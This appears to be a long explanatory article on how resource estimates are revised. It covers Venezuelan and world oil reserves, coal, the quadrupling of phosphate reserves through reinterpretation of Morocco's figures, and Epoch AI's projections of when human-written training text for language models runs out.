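Each percentage point increase in the recovery rate adds 13 billion barrels to Venezuela's reserves. The state oil company, PDVSA, attributed a jump of 82 billion barrels in its 2011 annual report to revised recovery rates, and an increase of just over six percentage points would have been enough to produce it.

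A recovery factor of 20% is physically plausible. In 2009 the USGS estimated that the Belt could hold up to 650 billion barrels of producible oil, about half the oil in place. But Perkins (2017), in *Venezuela's oil reserves kick into reverse*, notes that this assessment did not consider whether the oil would be profitable to produce, as it must be to count as reserves. The USGS estimate therefore supports Venezuela's claim to an enormous resource but is little evidence of the size of its reserves.

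High oil prices are a better defence of Venezuela's reported reserves, but reserves that depend on a high price should fall when the price does. Oil sold for more than $100 a barrel in 2011, which made the cost of diluting or upgrading heavy oil look manageable. By 2015 Rystad Energy calculated that more than half of Venezuela's oil would be unprofitable with oil below $60, compared with about 10% of Saudi Arabia's. Oil was about $45 in mid-2017, yet Venezuela still reported 302 billion barrels. Rystad put the country's proved reserves at 8 billion barrels and its proved plus probable (2P) reserves at 17 billion.

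OPEC's 2026 report still lists 303.7 billion barrels for Venezuela. The experts who spoke to Associated Press thought 60 to 120 billion was more realistic. Rystad's latest estimate of economically viable reserves is 60 billion, up from 27 billion in 2024. The 60 billion estimate assumes that the United States lifts its sanctions and that Venezuela gains better technology, political stability and good conditions for investors. None of these conditions had been met when Garip wrote, so Rystad's figure could easily fall again.

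Even the sceptics think Venezuela has a lot of oil. Brattle notes that a quarter of the official figure for the Belt would still rank among the world's ten largest reserves. Luis Pacheco, a former PDVSA executive, called the argument a "red herring" for investors, because 50 billion barrels would be enough to produce 3 million a day for 45 years.

### The world ratio without the disputed barrels

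BP's series puts world reserves at 1,732 billion barrels at the end of 2020 and the reserves-to-production ratio at 53.4 years, which implies output of about 32.4 billion barrels a year. The calculation below removes each disputed increase in turn. For Venezuela, it replaces the official figure with the experts' estimate of 60 to 120 billion barrels.

| Reserves counted | World reserves (billion barrels) | R/P (years) |
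|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,732 | 53 |
| Without Canada's oil sands | 1,569 | 48 |
| Also without the five Gulf increases | 1,332 | 41 |
| Also with Venezuela at 60–120 billion | 1,089–1,149 | 34–35 |

The published ratio rose by almost 24 years between 1980 and 2020. Without these barrels it would have risen by only four to six years, some of which came from lower output during the pandemic in 2020. Most of the apparent improvement therefore depends on three decisions about what to count as reserves.

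The lowest result is probably too pessimistic. It excludes the Gulf increases, including Saudi Arabia's, and the Canadian oil sands, even though companies sell oil from them every day. It still counts that oil in production, which lowers the ratio slightly. Adding back only the 85 billion Saudi barrels raises the ratio to between 36 and 38 years. Adding back the oil sands as well raises it to between 41 and 43.

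Owen and colleagues did a similar exercise with older data. BP's June 2009 report put reserves at 1,258 billion barrels and the ratio at 42 years. Owen's team averaged the estimates of several independent authors and got 903 billion barrels of conventional oil, or 30 years at the same output. Many of those authors were convinced oil production was about to peak, and on average they expected a decline to begin between 2010 and 2015. Total output, including shale and oil sands, instead rose from 29.7 billion barrels in 2008 to about 33.5 billion in 2015.

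The 58-year ratio for 2025, from OPEC's figures, already excludes Canada's oil sands. Counting only 60 to 120 billion barrels for Venezuela would lower it to between 49 and 51 years. Removing the Gulf increases as well would lower it to between 40 and 42 years.

The exhaustion date implied by the ratio moves back in all of these versions. Even with a ratio of 34 years in 2020, the date would have moved from about 2010, as implied in 1980, to 2054. The disputed barrels inflate the rise in the ratio, but the date would have kept moving back without them.

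### When have reserves fallen?

Accounting can also reduce reported reserves. For years, published figures for the Soviet Union and its successor states included "proved, probable and some possible" oil. In 1995 the description changed to "proved and some probable", and UKERC found that Oil & Gas Journal's figure dropped in 1996. World Oil used a different Eastern Bloc classification from 1991 to 1995, and in those years its estimate was twice as high as before or afterwards. The difference was large enough to distort its world total.

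In the most famous company case, Shell announced in January 2004 that about a fifth of its proved reserves did not meet the SEC's standard of reasonable certainty, and it moved them to less certain categories. Much of this oil and gas was in projects that Shell had not yet committed to developing, and the company expected to move most of it back as those projects advanced. But investors had relied on the higher figure. Shell's chairman lost his job in the scandal, and regulators in the United States and Britain fined the company. The revision barely affected the world ratio, because the largest private companies hold such a small share of the world's oil.

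National coal reserves have fallen much further. In 2004 Germany removed almost all of its hard coal from its reported reserves. The coal was still underground, but for years it had been unprofitable to mine without heavy subsidies. According to Visualizing Energy, countries define coal reserves more loosely than oil reserves and may include coal that isn't worth mining. Coal is also easy to find in large quantities. A country that reports centuries of supply has little reason to pay for a new survey, so an old estimate can remain in use long after the mines have become unprofitable.

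Such cuts explain only part of the long fall in the world coal ratio. In BP's series the ratio roughly halved between 2000 and 2010 and has since recovered a little. Coal output grew by about two-thirds in that decade, mostly because of China, while reserves fell by about an eighth. The growth in output alone would have reduced the ratio by 40%. R/P can therefore fall quickly without a shortage or a large correction to reserves.

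Estimates can also shrink before the oil is counted as reserves. In 2014 EIA cut its estimate of the technically recoverable oil in California's Monterey shale by more than 95%. The earlier estimate had assumed that wells across a wide area would yield far more than later drilling suggested. The rock there is folded and broken, so methods that worked in the flatter shales of Texas and North Dakota did poorly. Companies had not booked the oil as proved reserves, so the cut did not change the American R/P. It would have brought forward the exhaustion date in any forecast that divided the whole resource by annual output.

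### Why do some estimates creep up and others collapse?

The difference depends largely on who makes the estimate and what happens if it is wrong. Proved estimates are deliberately cautious, and listed companies must review them every year, so small upward revisions are normal.

Adding the estimates together makes the total more cautious still, which UKERC illustrates with dice. A single die has an 83% chance of showing more than one, so one is a cautious estimate of the result. Adding two such estimates gives two, but a pair of dice has a 97% chance of totalling more than two. An equally cautious estimate for the pair would be four, twice the simple sum, because the pair has an 83% chance of exceeding it. The same thing happens when companies add up the reserves of fields and compilers add up those of countries. One analyst cited by UKERC thought that a proper calculation could more than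 double the figure for the world's proved reserves.

A government that doesn't publish its field data faces no such discipline. It may want a higher quota, bigger loans or more prestige, and it can leave an old figure unchanged when prices fall or its fields age. The error then builds up until somebody applies a stricter standard and corrects it all at once. Shell's case was similar on a smaller scale, although its investors and regulators found out much sooner.

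Cautious and exaggerated reserve estimates can offset each other in a world total. For 2007, BP's proved estimate and IHS Energy's central estimate were both about 1,240 billion barrels. A proved total should be well below a central one, so at least one was wrong, and UKERC saw no way to tell which.

The next large correction may be to Venezuela's reserves. In August 2026 President Trump announced a deal that he said would give the United States control of 65 billion barrels of Venezuela's proved reserves. Monaldi told the Associated Press that only 10 to 15 billion would qualify as proved in the short term. Luisa Palacios, a former chair of the refiner Citgo, suspected that the 65 billion was oil in place, in which case about 3 billion would be proved. The company that runs the fields isn't publicly traded, so the SEC's rules don't require it to publish an estimate. Other oil companies investing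 in Venezuela would probably want to certify their own share, as Chevron already does, and those figures could be far lower than the ones Venezuela has reported since 2011.

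## Why did estimates of phosphate reserves quadruple after 2010?

The estimates quadrupled mainly because researchers reinterpreted old figures for Morocco. The USGS put world reserves of phosphate rock at 16 billion tonnes in its 2010 summary and 65 billion in its 2011 summary. Morocco accounted for 90% of the increase, and its new figure came from a paper published in 1998.

Phosphate rock is the raw material for nearly all phosphate fertiliser. Phosphorus is one of the three main nutrients that farmers supply to crops, along with nitrogen and potassium, and it has no substitute. A lasting shortage would reduce harvests, which is why the size of the reserves has attracted attention.

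### Peak phosphorus

Warnings about phosphate supply go back more than a century. Van Kauwenbergh (2010), in *World Phosphate Rock Reserves and Resources*, notes that American conservationists wanted to ban exports in the early twentieth century. In 1971 a workshop at the Institute of Ecology in Chicago concluded that known reserves might last 90 to 130 years. In 1993 two US government researchers estimated that they would last 50 years.

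The best-known projection came from Dana Cordell and two colleagues, who estimated in 2009 that phosphate output would peak in about 2033 and then decline as reserves ran down. Like Hubbert's forecast for American oil, theirs used a bell-shaped curve, which peaks when people have mined half of all the rock they ever will. The date therefore depends heavily on the assumed total. Cordell's team based its total on the USGS reserve estimate of 15,000 million tonnes, according to *Comment on* (Scholz and Wellmer, 2015), a reply to critics of the later revision.

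A rough calculation gives almost the same date. Scholz and Wellmer's figures imply that miners had already extracted about 8,000 million tonnes. If only the 15,000 million tonnes of reserves remained, the amount left to mine before the peak would be:

(8,000 + 15,000) ÷ 2 − 8,000 = 3,500 million tonnes

At 160 million tonnes a year, that would take 22 years, so output would peak around 2030. But this calculation assumes that reserves, which are a working stock, are all the phosphate left.

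### How Morocco's reserves rose ninefold

In September 2010 Steven Van Kauwenbergh, a geologist at the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC) in Alabama, estimated world reserves at 60,000 million tonnes of concentrate, which is phosphate rock processed to a saleable grade. He raised Morocco's reserves from the USGS figure of 5,700 million tonnes to 51,000 million. For the rest of the world he estimated 9,000 million tonnes, compared with the USGS's 10,300 million.

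Van Kauwenbergh based his Moroccan estimate on a 1998 paper by A. Gharbi that listed the volume of ore in each of the country's main phosphate fields. He assumed that each cubic metre of ore weighed two tonnes and that companies could mine 95% of it. He then estimated how much concentrate the ore would yield and subtracted what Morocco had produced since 1985. He did no new exploration and used no confidential data.

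| Field | Ore (million cubic metres) | Ore (million tonnes) | Reserves as concentrate (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khouribga | 37,370 | 74,740 | 28,000 |
| Ganntour | 30,750 | 61,500 | 22,000 |
| Bu Craa (Western Sahara) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Total | 69,120 | 138,240 | 51,000 |

At Khouribga, the upper beds make up 36% of the thickness of the phosphate rock. Washing and screening are enough to upgrade this ore, and 1.8 tonnes of it yield one tonne of concentrate. The other 64% needs flotation, in which air bubbles separate the minerals, and a tonne of concentrate takes 3.3 tonnes of ore. The calculation for the field is:

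Ore mined: 74,740 × 0.95 = 71,000 million tonnes

Concentrate from the upper beds: 71,000 × 0.36 ÷ 1.8 = 14,200 million tonnes

Concentrate from the rest: 71,000 × 0.64 ÷ 3.3 = 13,800 million tonnes

Less past production: 14,200 + 13,800 − 380 = about 28,000 million tonnes

Van Kauwenbergh left out a fourth field, Meskala, because nobody had developed it. He also left out the unexplored parts of Khouribga and Ganntour.

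The 2010 report involved no drilling, but Gharbi's figures reflected earlier exploration. In 1989 OCP, Morocco's state phosphate company, reported that it had explored 18% of the Ganntour deposit, and by 1998 the share was 30%. The USGS estimate of Morocco's reserves fell slightly over the same period, so it may well have been out of date.

Higher prices also justified some increase in the estimates. Until the mid-1990s, US government estimates counted phosphate as reserves only if companies could produce it for less than $40 a tonne, including a 15% return on investment. The limit for a broader category, the reserve base, was $100. By 2010 phosphate rock was selling for about $80 to $110 a tonne, and Van Kauwenbergh called the old limits "simply inappropriate". But he also used an inflation factor of 1.77 for 1988 to 2010. If the limits were in 1988 dollars, they would have been about $71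 and $177 by 2010, and prices would have passed the lower limit but stayed well short of the higher one.

Van Kauwenbergh had no data on Moroccan mining costs. He wrote that it was "not known if all of this phosphate rock is truly producible" at current costs and prices, and he described the study as preliminary. The USGS nevertheless raised its estimate of Morocco's reserves to 50,000 million tonnes within months, citing his report and information from the Moroccan producer.

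### What happened to the projected dates?

At IFDC's production figure of about 160 million tonnes a year, the reserves-to-production ratio (R/P) nearly quadrupled:

Before: 16,000 ÷ 160 = 100 years

After: 60,000 ÷ 160 = 375 years

The effect on a Hubbert-style peak is just as large. If 60,000 million tonnes remain instead of 15,000 million, miners would have to extract another 26,000 million tonnes to reach the halfway point. At 160 million tonnes a year, that moves the peak from about 2030 to about 2170.

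The dates in later papers moved too, though not all by that much. Edixhoven, Gupta and Savenije (2014) summarise several of them in *Recent revisions of phosphate rock reserves and resources*. Koppelaar and Weikard (2013) found that output would peak around 2050 if reserves were fixed at the new level, and in the twenty-second century or later if other known deposits became usable. A world shortage of reserves can't explain the 2050 peak, because even at 250 million tonnes a year, the level they expected by 2100, the world would have used only about 15% of the new reserves by 2050. Their model must therefore include another limit on output, such as how quickly particular countries can mine.

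Rosemarin and colleagues (2011) instead estimated when reserves of 65,000 million tonnes would run out. They calculated that, with population growth, the reserves would last 261 years from 2011, until about 2272. If biofuels supplied 10% of the world's energy and the phosphorus in the waste was not fully recycled, they would last 137 years, until about 2148.

These are corrected figures. The original paper gave 172 and 48 years because Rosemarin's team had counted from 2100 instead of 2011. Edixhoven and colleagues found the mistake after reviewers questioned the numbers, and correcting it made each exhaustion date 89 years later. Scholz and Wellmer still cited the 48-year figure in their 2015 reply.

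### Were Morocco's resources relabelled as reserves?

Edixhoven and colleagues argued that Van Kauwenbergh had simply converted the resources of three Moroccan fields into reserves. They traced Gharbi's figures to OCP's annual reports, which had listed similar volumes as resources for years. The 2000 report described them as resources of all qualities. Gharbi had also called them resources in a more detailed 1996 paper.

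Van Kauwenbergh had once agreed. In a 2006 book on African phosphate deposits, he called Gharbi's wording "a rather loose use of the term" and said that "resources" would probably have been more accurate. Four years later he counted the same ore as reserves without explaining the change. This is the most damaging point in the critique, because reserves are normally a small part of resources. For the United States, for example, his 2010 report listed 1,800 million tonnes of reserves and 49,000 million tonnes of resources.

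The distance between drill holes also suggests that much of the ore was poorly explored. US guidelines allow geologists to class phosphate as indicated, and so potentially as reserves, if the holes are no more than about 800 metres apart. If they are 800 to 1,600 metres apart, the phosphate is only inferred. OCP's 2000 report showed that 55% of Morocco's ore was in areas where the holes were more than 2,000 metres apart, and only 35% where they were less than 1,000 metres apart.

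Suppose we count only the ore in the more closely drilled areas. That is about 59,000 million tonnes, which would yield roughly 22,000 million tonnes of concentrate at Van Kauwenbergh's average rate. This includes some holes spaced more widely than the US guidelines allow, and some of the ore may be in the undeveloped Meskala field. Still, the result is close to several earlier estimates:

- A US Bureau of Mines study based on 1985 data put Morocco's recoverable phosphate at about 22,000 million tonnes.
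- OCP gave reserves of about 20,000 million tonnes in both 1994 and 2007.
- The USGS put Morocco's reserve base at 21,000 million tonnes in 2009.

These estimates are not fully independent, and some may refer to ore instead of concentrate. But they suggest that 20,000 to 22,000 million tonnes is a plausible, cautious figure for Morocco. With 22,000 million tonnes for Morocco and IFDC's 9,000 million for the rest of the world, the world ratio in 2010 would have been about 194 years, roughly half of IFDC's ratio but almost twice the old one.

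Edixhoven and colleagues blamed IFDC's simplified definitions for part of the problem. Van Kauwenbergh defined reserves as rock that companies could produce economically with existing technology, but he set no minimum standard for drilling, grade or bed thickness. He thought the USGS's more detailed system needed information that mining companies rarely published. The complaint was reasonable, but a lack of information about rock is a reason not to count it as reserves.

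The critique also revealed an error in the opposite direction. For almost two decades, English-language publications had reported OCP's cubic metres of ore as if they were tonnes. A cubic metre of ore weighs about two tonnes, so they had understated Morocco's resources by about half. While the critique was under review, the USGS confirmed making this mistake in a 1995 report. Morocco therefore had much more phosphate in the ground than most people had thought, regardless of how much was profitable to mine.

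### Mixing ore with concentrate

Annual production figures normally refer to concentrate, so the reserves in an R/P ratio should as well. Edixhoven and colleagues found that the USGS listed ore for several countries. South Africa's phosphate comes from poor igneous rock, and producers need about 6.7 tonnes of ore to make a tonne of concentrate. Van Kauwenbergh's conversion was:

1,624 × 0.95 ÷ 6.7 = 230 million tonnes

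The USGS listed 1,500 million tonnes for South Africa, and still does. Its figures for some other countries also appear to be tonnages of ore. In 2011 it raised its estimate of Syria's reserves from 100 million to 1,800 million tonnes, which was close to the ore resource that the Syrian producer had reported.

The estimate of Iraq's reserves changed even more abruptly. The USGS first listed them in 2012, at 5,800 million tonnes, and described the deposits as a discovery, although researchers had reported most of that ore decades earlier. By 2014 the USGS had cut the figure to 430 million tonnes, the ore reserve of the country's only working mine.

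The same confusion made some claims about the distant future too optimistic. In 2013 Van Kauwenbergh and colleagues divided 300,000 million tonnes of resources by annual production of 210 million and concluded that the world had enough for more than 1,400 years. But they had divided tonnes of ore by tonnes of concentrate. At the average yield Van Kauwenbergh had used for Morocco, the resources would last about 530 years, and much of the ore elsewhere is poorer. Even that figure assumes that all the ore will eventually be worth mining.

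Scholz and Wellmer accepted that the USGS had partly mixed the two units, but calculated that this made little difference to the world total. Converting everything to concentrate reduced the 2014 reserve estimate from 67,000 million tonnes to 64,000 million, or to 58,300 million in the worst case.

They were right about the total, but the conversion matters much more outside Morocco. Morocco's 50,000 million tonnes were already counted as concentrate, so the entire reduction applies to other countries. Their combined reserves fall from 17,000 million tonnes to 8,300 million in the worst case. In 2013 Scholz and Amit Roy, the head of IFDC, estimated that the reserves outside Morocco could supply the whole world for 85 years. At the same consumption of 200 million tonnes a year, 8,300 million tonnes would last about 42 years.

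### The case for the new figures

Scholz and Wellmer found no evidence that 50,000 million tonnes was an unreasonable estimate of Morocco's reserves. They rejected fixed rules for drill holes because geology varies so much between sites. Morocco's phosphate plateaus cover more than 10,000 square kilometres, so a one-kilometre grid would require about 10,000 holes, many of little use to OCP, the state phosphate company. They also noted that Australia had dropped its recommended drilling grid for coal and left the decision to a qualified expert.

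This weakens the argument based on drill spacing, since holes 2,000 metres apart may be enough where a bed is very uniform. But Scholz and Wellmer also described the plateaus as having a complex geological history, with both uniform and highly variable ore. Someone would still have to show that the widely spaced holes were in the uniform parts. Their argument also doesn't address the missing cost data.

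They also objected, more broadly, that Edixhoven and colleagues had treated reserves as static. World copper output more than quadrupled after 1960 while copper's reserves-to-production ratio stayed around 40 years, and they saw no reason why phosphate miners should be less inventive. They added that the phosphate ratio was rising even with Morocco excluded. This point is less persuasive than the copper example because some of the increases elsewhere may have come from counting ore rather than concentrate.

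In *Comments by Joost Edixhoven (Referee)*, Edixhoven (2015) replied that Scholz and Wellmer had misrepresented the critique. He said the critique had not ignored that reserves change over time. The published paper supports him, since he and his colleagues had written that using up today's reserves would not mean the end of phosphate. They objected that relabelling resources gives no information about how fast reserves can grow.

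Scholz and Wellmer also argued that the world could afford more expensive phosphate. Average consumption in 2011 was about 30 kilograms a person, which would cost $6 a year at $200 a tonne. A tenfold price increase would bring that to $60, compared with roughly $700 a person for energy. Higher prices would make poorer and deeper deposits profitable, although Scholz and Wellmer acknowledged that such prices might worsen inequality in access to phosphorus.

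It is uncertain how far higher prices could extend supply. Scholz and Wellmer suggested that the Western Phosphate Field in the United States could eventually provide at least 1,000 years of world output at the 2010 rate. Edixhoven and colleagues pointed out that about 70% of the field lies between 1,500 and 9,000 metres down, while the world's deepest mine reaches about 4,000 metres. Remote-controlled machines may make deeper mining possible, but nobody has shown that they could extract phosphate from most of this field.

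Scholz, Wellmer and colleagues expect phosphorus demand to rise by 40% by 2060 (*The dynamics of increasing mineral resources and improving resource efficiency*, 2024). They estimate that the phosphorus people consume in food is only 5% to 10% of the amount needed to grow it. Recycling and more careful use of fertiliser could therefore extend supply without any change in reserves.

The two sides largely agree that the world is not about to run out of phosphate, but they disagree about how much of Morocco's ore should count as reserves. Settling that would take detailed drilling and cost data from OCP. IFDC planned a second, more definitive study with producers and governments, but Edixhoven and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no such inventory existed yet. Scholz and Wellmer wanted an international committee to assess phosphate regularly. They thought the old reserve base was the best measure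 of future supply, but the USGS had stopped publishing it because the Bureau of Mines, which had provided the cost models, no longer existed.

### The 2026 figures

The latest USGS summary, *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026), puts world reserves at 73,000 million tonnes and 2025 output at 250 million. The previous year's summary (Jasinski, 2025) put reserves at 74,000 million tonnes. The decrease came from lower figures for China, Australia and Jordan. In the table below, the output for the 2011 summary is the 2010 figure that Scholz and Wellmer used.

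| USGS summary | World reserves (million tonnes) | Morocco (million tonnes) | Other countries (million tonnes) | World output in the previous year (million tonnes) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16,000 | 5,700 | 10,300 | 158 | 101 |
| 2011 | 65,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 179 | 364 |
| 2025 | 74,000 | 50,000 | 24,000 | 240 | 308 |
| 2026 | 73,000 | 50,000 | 23,000 | 250 | 292 |

The revision moved the exhaustion date implied by the ratio from about 2110 to 2374 in a single year. By the 2026 summary the date had moved closer, to 2317, because output has grown by 40% since 2010, while reserves have risen by only 12% since the 2011 summary.

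Reserves outside Morocco have more than doubled since the 2010 summary, but some of that increase is doubtful. Egypt's reserves have risen from 100 million to 2,800 million tonnes. In 2010 Van Kauwenbergh estimated them at 51 million tonnes of concentrate and the country's resources at 3,400 million tonnes of ore, so the new figure looks much more like his estimate of resources. The USGS still warns that it has only ore figures for some reserves. Only 120 million of Australia's 800 million tonnes meet the mining industry's reporting code.

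Recent projects have done little to change the world total. Jasinski lists large new mines under development in Canada, the Republic of the Congo, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, all due after 2028. Senegal's reserves are still only 50 million tonnes. The other three countries have too little to be listed separately in the reserves table, and all the unlisted countries together have 800 million tonnes, about 1% of the total. In October 2025 the US government approved a new mine in Idaho, but it will replace one that is due to run out within a decade.

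According to Van Kauwenbergh, American phosphate producers, like oil companies, prove new reserves only 10 to 20 years before they need them. The country's reserves have stayed at around 1,000 million tonnes since the late 1980s, although its mines have probably produced more than that since then. But reserves may be getting harder to replace. Producers in Florida now face shrinking reserves and poorer ore, and American imports have risen.

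### One country's reserves

The world ratio is a poor guide to the supply available to any particular country. Morocco has 68% of the reserves but mined only 14% of the world's phosphate in 2025. At that rate its reserves would last almost 1,400 years. The ratio for all other countries combined is 107 years. China, which produces 44% of the world's phosphate, has a ratio of only 31 years.

If the other countries ran out, Morocco's reported reserves could in theory supply the world for 200 years at the current rate, but it would have to produce about seven times as much as it does now. In 2010 OCP planned to raise its capacity from about 25 million tonnes a year to between 45 and 50 million. In 2025 the country produced 36 million. Morocco's large reserves don't guarantee that it will have enough mines, processing plants and ports in time.

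They also offer little protection against a sudden interruption in supply. Phosphate rock prices surged in early 2026 after Egypt suspended exports, according to Le360's *IEA*, a news report on an International Energy Agency study. Egypt had mined only about 2% of the world's phosphate the year before.

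## How were the dates for running out of AI training text calculated?

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, estimated how much usable human-written text exists and projected when the largest training dataset would reach that size. In 2022 their central estimate was that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Two years later they moved the date to 2028, mainly because they now thought far more of the existing text was usable.

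The 2028 date is when a single model's training dataset would equal the whole usable stock of text. Training doesn't use up text the way driving uses up petrol, so developers could go on using the same text after that, but their datasets could grow only as fast as people wrote more.

### Why did developers want more text?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, average about 0.8 of an English word, so a 1,000-word article is about 1,250 tokens. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions.

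Models with more parameters can learn more, but they need more text to do it. The amount of computation is roughly:

training computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training computation is measured in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. The best dataset size grows with the square root of the computing budget, so a developer with 100 times the computing power should train a model with 10 times the parameters on 10 times the text.

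Training datasets grew quickly, from about 370 billion words for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is growth by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

### The 2022 projection

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made separate estimates for high-quality and low-quality text. They had no direct measure of quality, so they looked at the text developers were already using. Most of it had passed a filter, such as peer review for scientific papers or readers' votes for web pages.

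They could estimate the supply of three ingredients. For scientific papers, for example, they multiplied up to 170 million papers by 6,000 words each to get about 1 trillion words. The midpoints of their ranges were about 2.3 trillion words of computer code, 0.8 trillion of papers and 1.2 trillion of books, or 4.3 trillion in total. They assumed that these ingredients would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, roughly as in existing ones. Using 40%:

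4.3 ÷ 0.40 = about 11 trillion words

The published median was slightly lower, at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Epoch AI later rounded this to 10 trillion tokens. The calculation fixed the proportions of each type of text, so the supply of books, papers and code limited the total no matter how much good web text there was.

The largest dataset at the time had about 2 trillion words, and dataset size was doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the largest would reach 9 trillion words in about three years, in late 2025. The full model gave an earlier median of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. The paper's abstract reported this as "likely before 2026", based on the end of the interval.

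For low-quality text, the researchers combined five estimates, based on sources such as web crawls, social media and recorded speech. The median was 741 trillion words, and the range was 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. They thought a single company such as Google could probably obtain about 100 trillion words. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record everybody's calls, messages and video meetings. The median date at which datasets would become as large as the low-quality stock was 2032 if they kept growing as before, and 2040 if computing power limited their growth. The paper summarised the range as 2030 to 2050.

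In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary of the paper, the researchers cautioned that their conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions", including that developers would make no major advances in getting more out of the same data. They also polled members of their team, who gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040.

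### The 2024 estimate of the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a new paper also called *Will we run out of data?*, started from the web instead of from books and papers. To estimate the number of pages in Google's index, they took 100 words, measured what share of pages in a large web sample contained each one, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word is on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. That was also their median estimate, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

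They estimated that those pages contain 510 trillion tokens of text, or about 2,000 per page. This figure is very rough. Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results as the data service the researchers used, so using the search page would have roughly halved the total.

The researchers then made two adjustments to turn the data stock into an effective stock. Drawing on filtering experiments, they judged that 10% to 40% of web text was good enough to use. Other experiments had shown that developers can train on the same text several times, which is worth having two to five times as much text. Multiplying the low ends, the middle values and the high ends of these ranges gives:

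Low: 510 × 0.10 × 2 = about 100 trillion tokens

Middle: 510 × 0.20 × 3.2 = about 330 trillion tokens

High: 510 × 0.40 × 5 = about 1,000 trillion tokens

The middle row uses geometric midpoints, such as 20%, which is twice 10% and half of 40%. Ordinary averages would give 400 trillion or more. Epoch AI's published estimate was 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The close match is partly luck, because this calculation ignores uncertainty about the size of the web and assumes both adjustments reach their extremes together.

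### Two projections of demand

To turn the stock into a date, the researchers projected the size of future datasets in two ways and combined the results.

One projection extended the historical trend, in which datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this means multiplying by 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year. If S is the effective stock and D is the largest dataset today, the number of years until a dataset matches the stock is:

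n = log₁₀(S ÷ D) ÷ 0.38

With 300 trillion tokens in the stock and 15 trillion in Llama 3's dataset, n is 3.4 years. Counting from April 2024 gives a projected exhaustion date of September 2027.

The other projection started from computing power, which was growing about fourfold a year according to *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press report on the study. Since the best dataset size grows with the square root of computing power, datasets should double each year. Growing from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion takes 4.3 doublings, so the projected date is August 2028.

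Both rough dates are close to the published median of 2028, which has an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Uncertainty about the stock explains less than half of that range, because even the tenfold difference between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens changes the date by only 2.6 years if datasets grow at the historical rate. Most of the rest must come from uncertainty about how quickly datasets will grow.

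Epoch AI also calculated that the stock was large enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough compute to train a model with about 20 trillion parameters on about 400 trillion tokens.

### Earlier dates with overtraining

Developers often use more than 20 tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. It wastes some computing power during training but produces a smaller model, which is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the optimal ratio.

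Overtraining brings the date forward by less than these ratios suggest. If the computing budget stays the same, a developer who wants five times as many tokens per parameter has to shrink the model as well as enlarge the dataset. The dataset grows by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2. At the historical growth rate, datasets take about 11 months to grow that much, so the date moves from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires 10 times the text and brings the date forward by 2.6 years, to 2025. Epoch AI's own model gave the same two dates.

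Whether such extreme overtraining makes sense depends on how sensitive customers are to price. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that divides its computing power between training a model and running it. The more strongly demand responds to price, the more the developer gains from a small, cheap model. The most profitable ratio was close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter under one set of assumptions and about 100 times that under another.

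### Why did the date move from 2024 to 2028?

Epoch AI gave two reasons for the change. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could be better for training than curated collections such as books and papers, which increased the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. The finding about repetition increased it by another two to five times. Together these factors multiply the stock by between 10 and 25:

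log₁₀(10) ÷ 0.38 = 2.6 years

log₁₀(25) ÷ 0.38 = 3.7 years

Adding these to the 2022 median of mid-2024 gives a date between early 2027 and early 2028, so Epoch AI's explanation accounts for nearly all of the change.

The date moved later because researchers reclassified existing material, as happened with Morocco's phosphate. New writing contributed almost nothing. In 2022 the researchers had assumed that high-quality text would grow by 4% to 5% a year, and two years of growth at that rate would have delayed the date by about five weeks. Their estimate of the total had not grown either. Their broad 2022 estimate of 741 trillion words is about 930 trillion tokens, more than the 510 trillion they started from in 2024, although the earlier figure also covered recorded speech.

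### How much time does more text buy?

Doubling the effective stock of text delays the date by 0.8 years, and multiplying it by ten delays it by 2.6 years. Additional oil reserves delay the date for oil by much more. The table compares the text calculation with the 1972 oil figures from *The Limits to Growth*, which started from a reserves-to-production ratio of 31 years.

| Size of the stock | Extra years for oil, constant output (R/P) | Extra years for oil, output growing 3.9% a year | Extra years for text, datasets growing 2.4 times a year |
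|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 31 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Five times as large | 124 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Ten times as large | 279 | 46 | 2.6 |

Faster growth explains much of the difference. Oil consumption growing at 3.9% a year takes 18 years to double, while datasets were doubling in less than 10 months. Epoch AI has also published a faster growth rate for language datasets, 3.7 times a year. At that rate, doubling the stock of text delays exhaustion by only about six months.

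Large errors in the estimated stock of text change the date only slightly. If the web is half the estimated size, text would run out less than 10 months earlier than projected. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding private social media posts and messages could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens but would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

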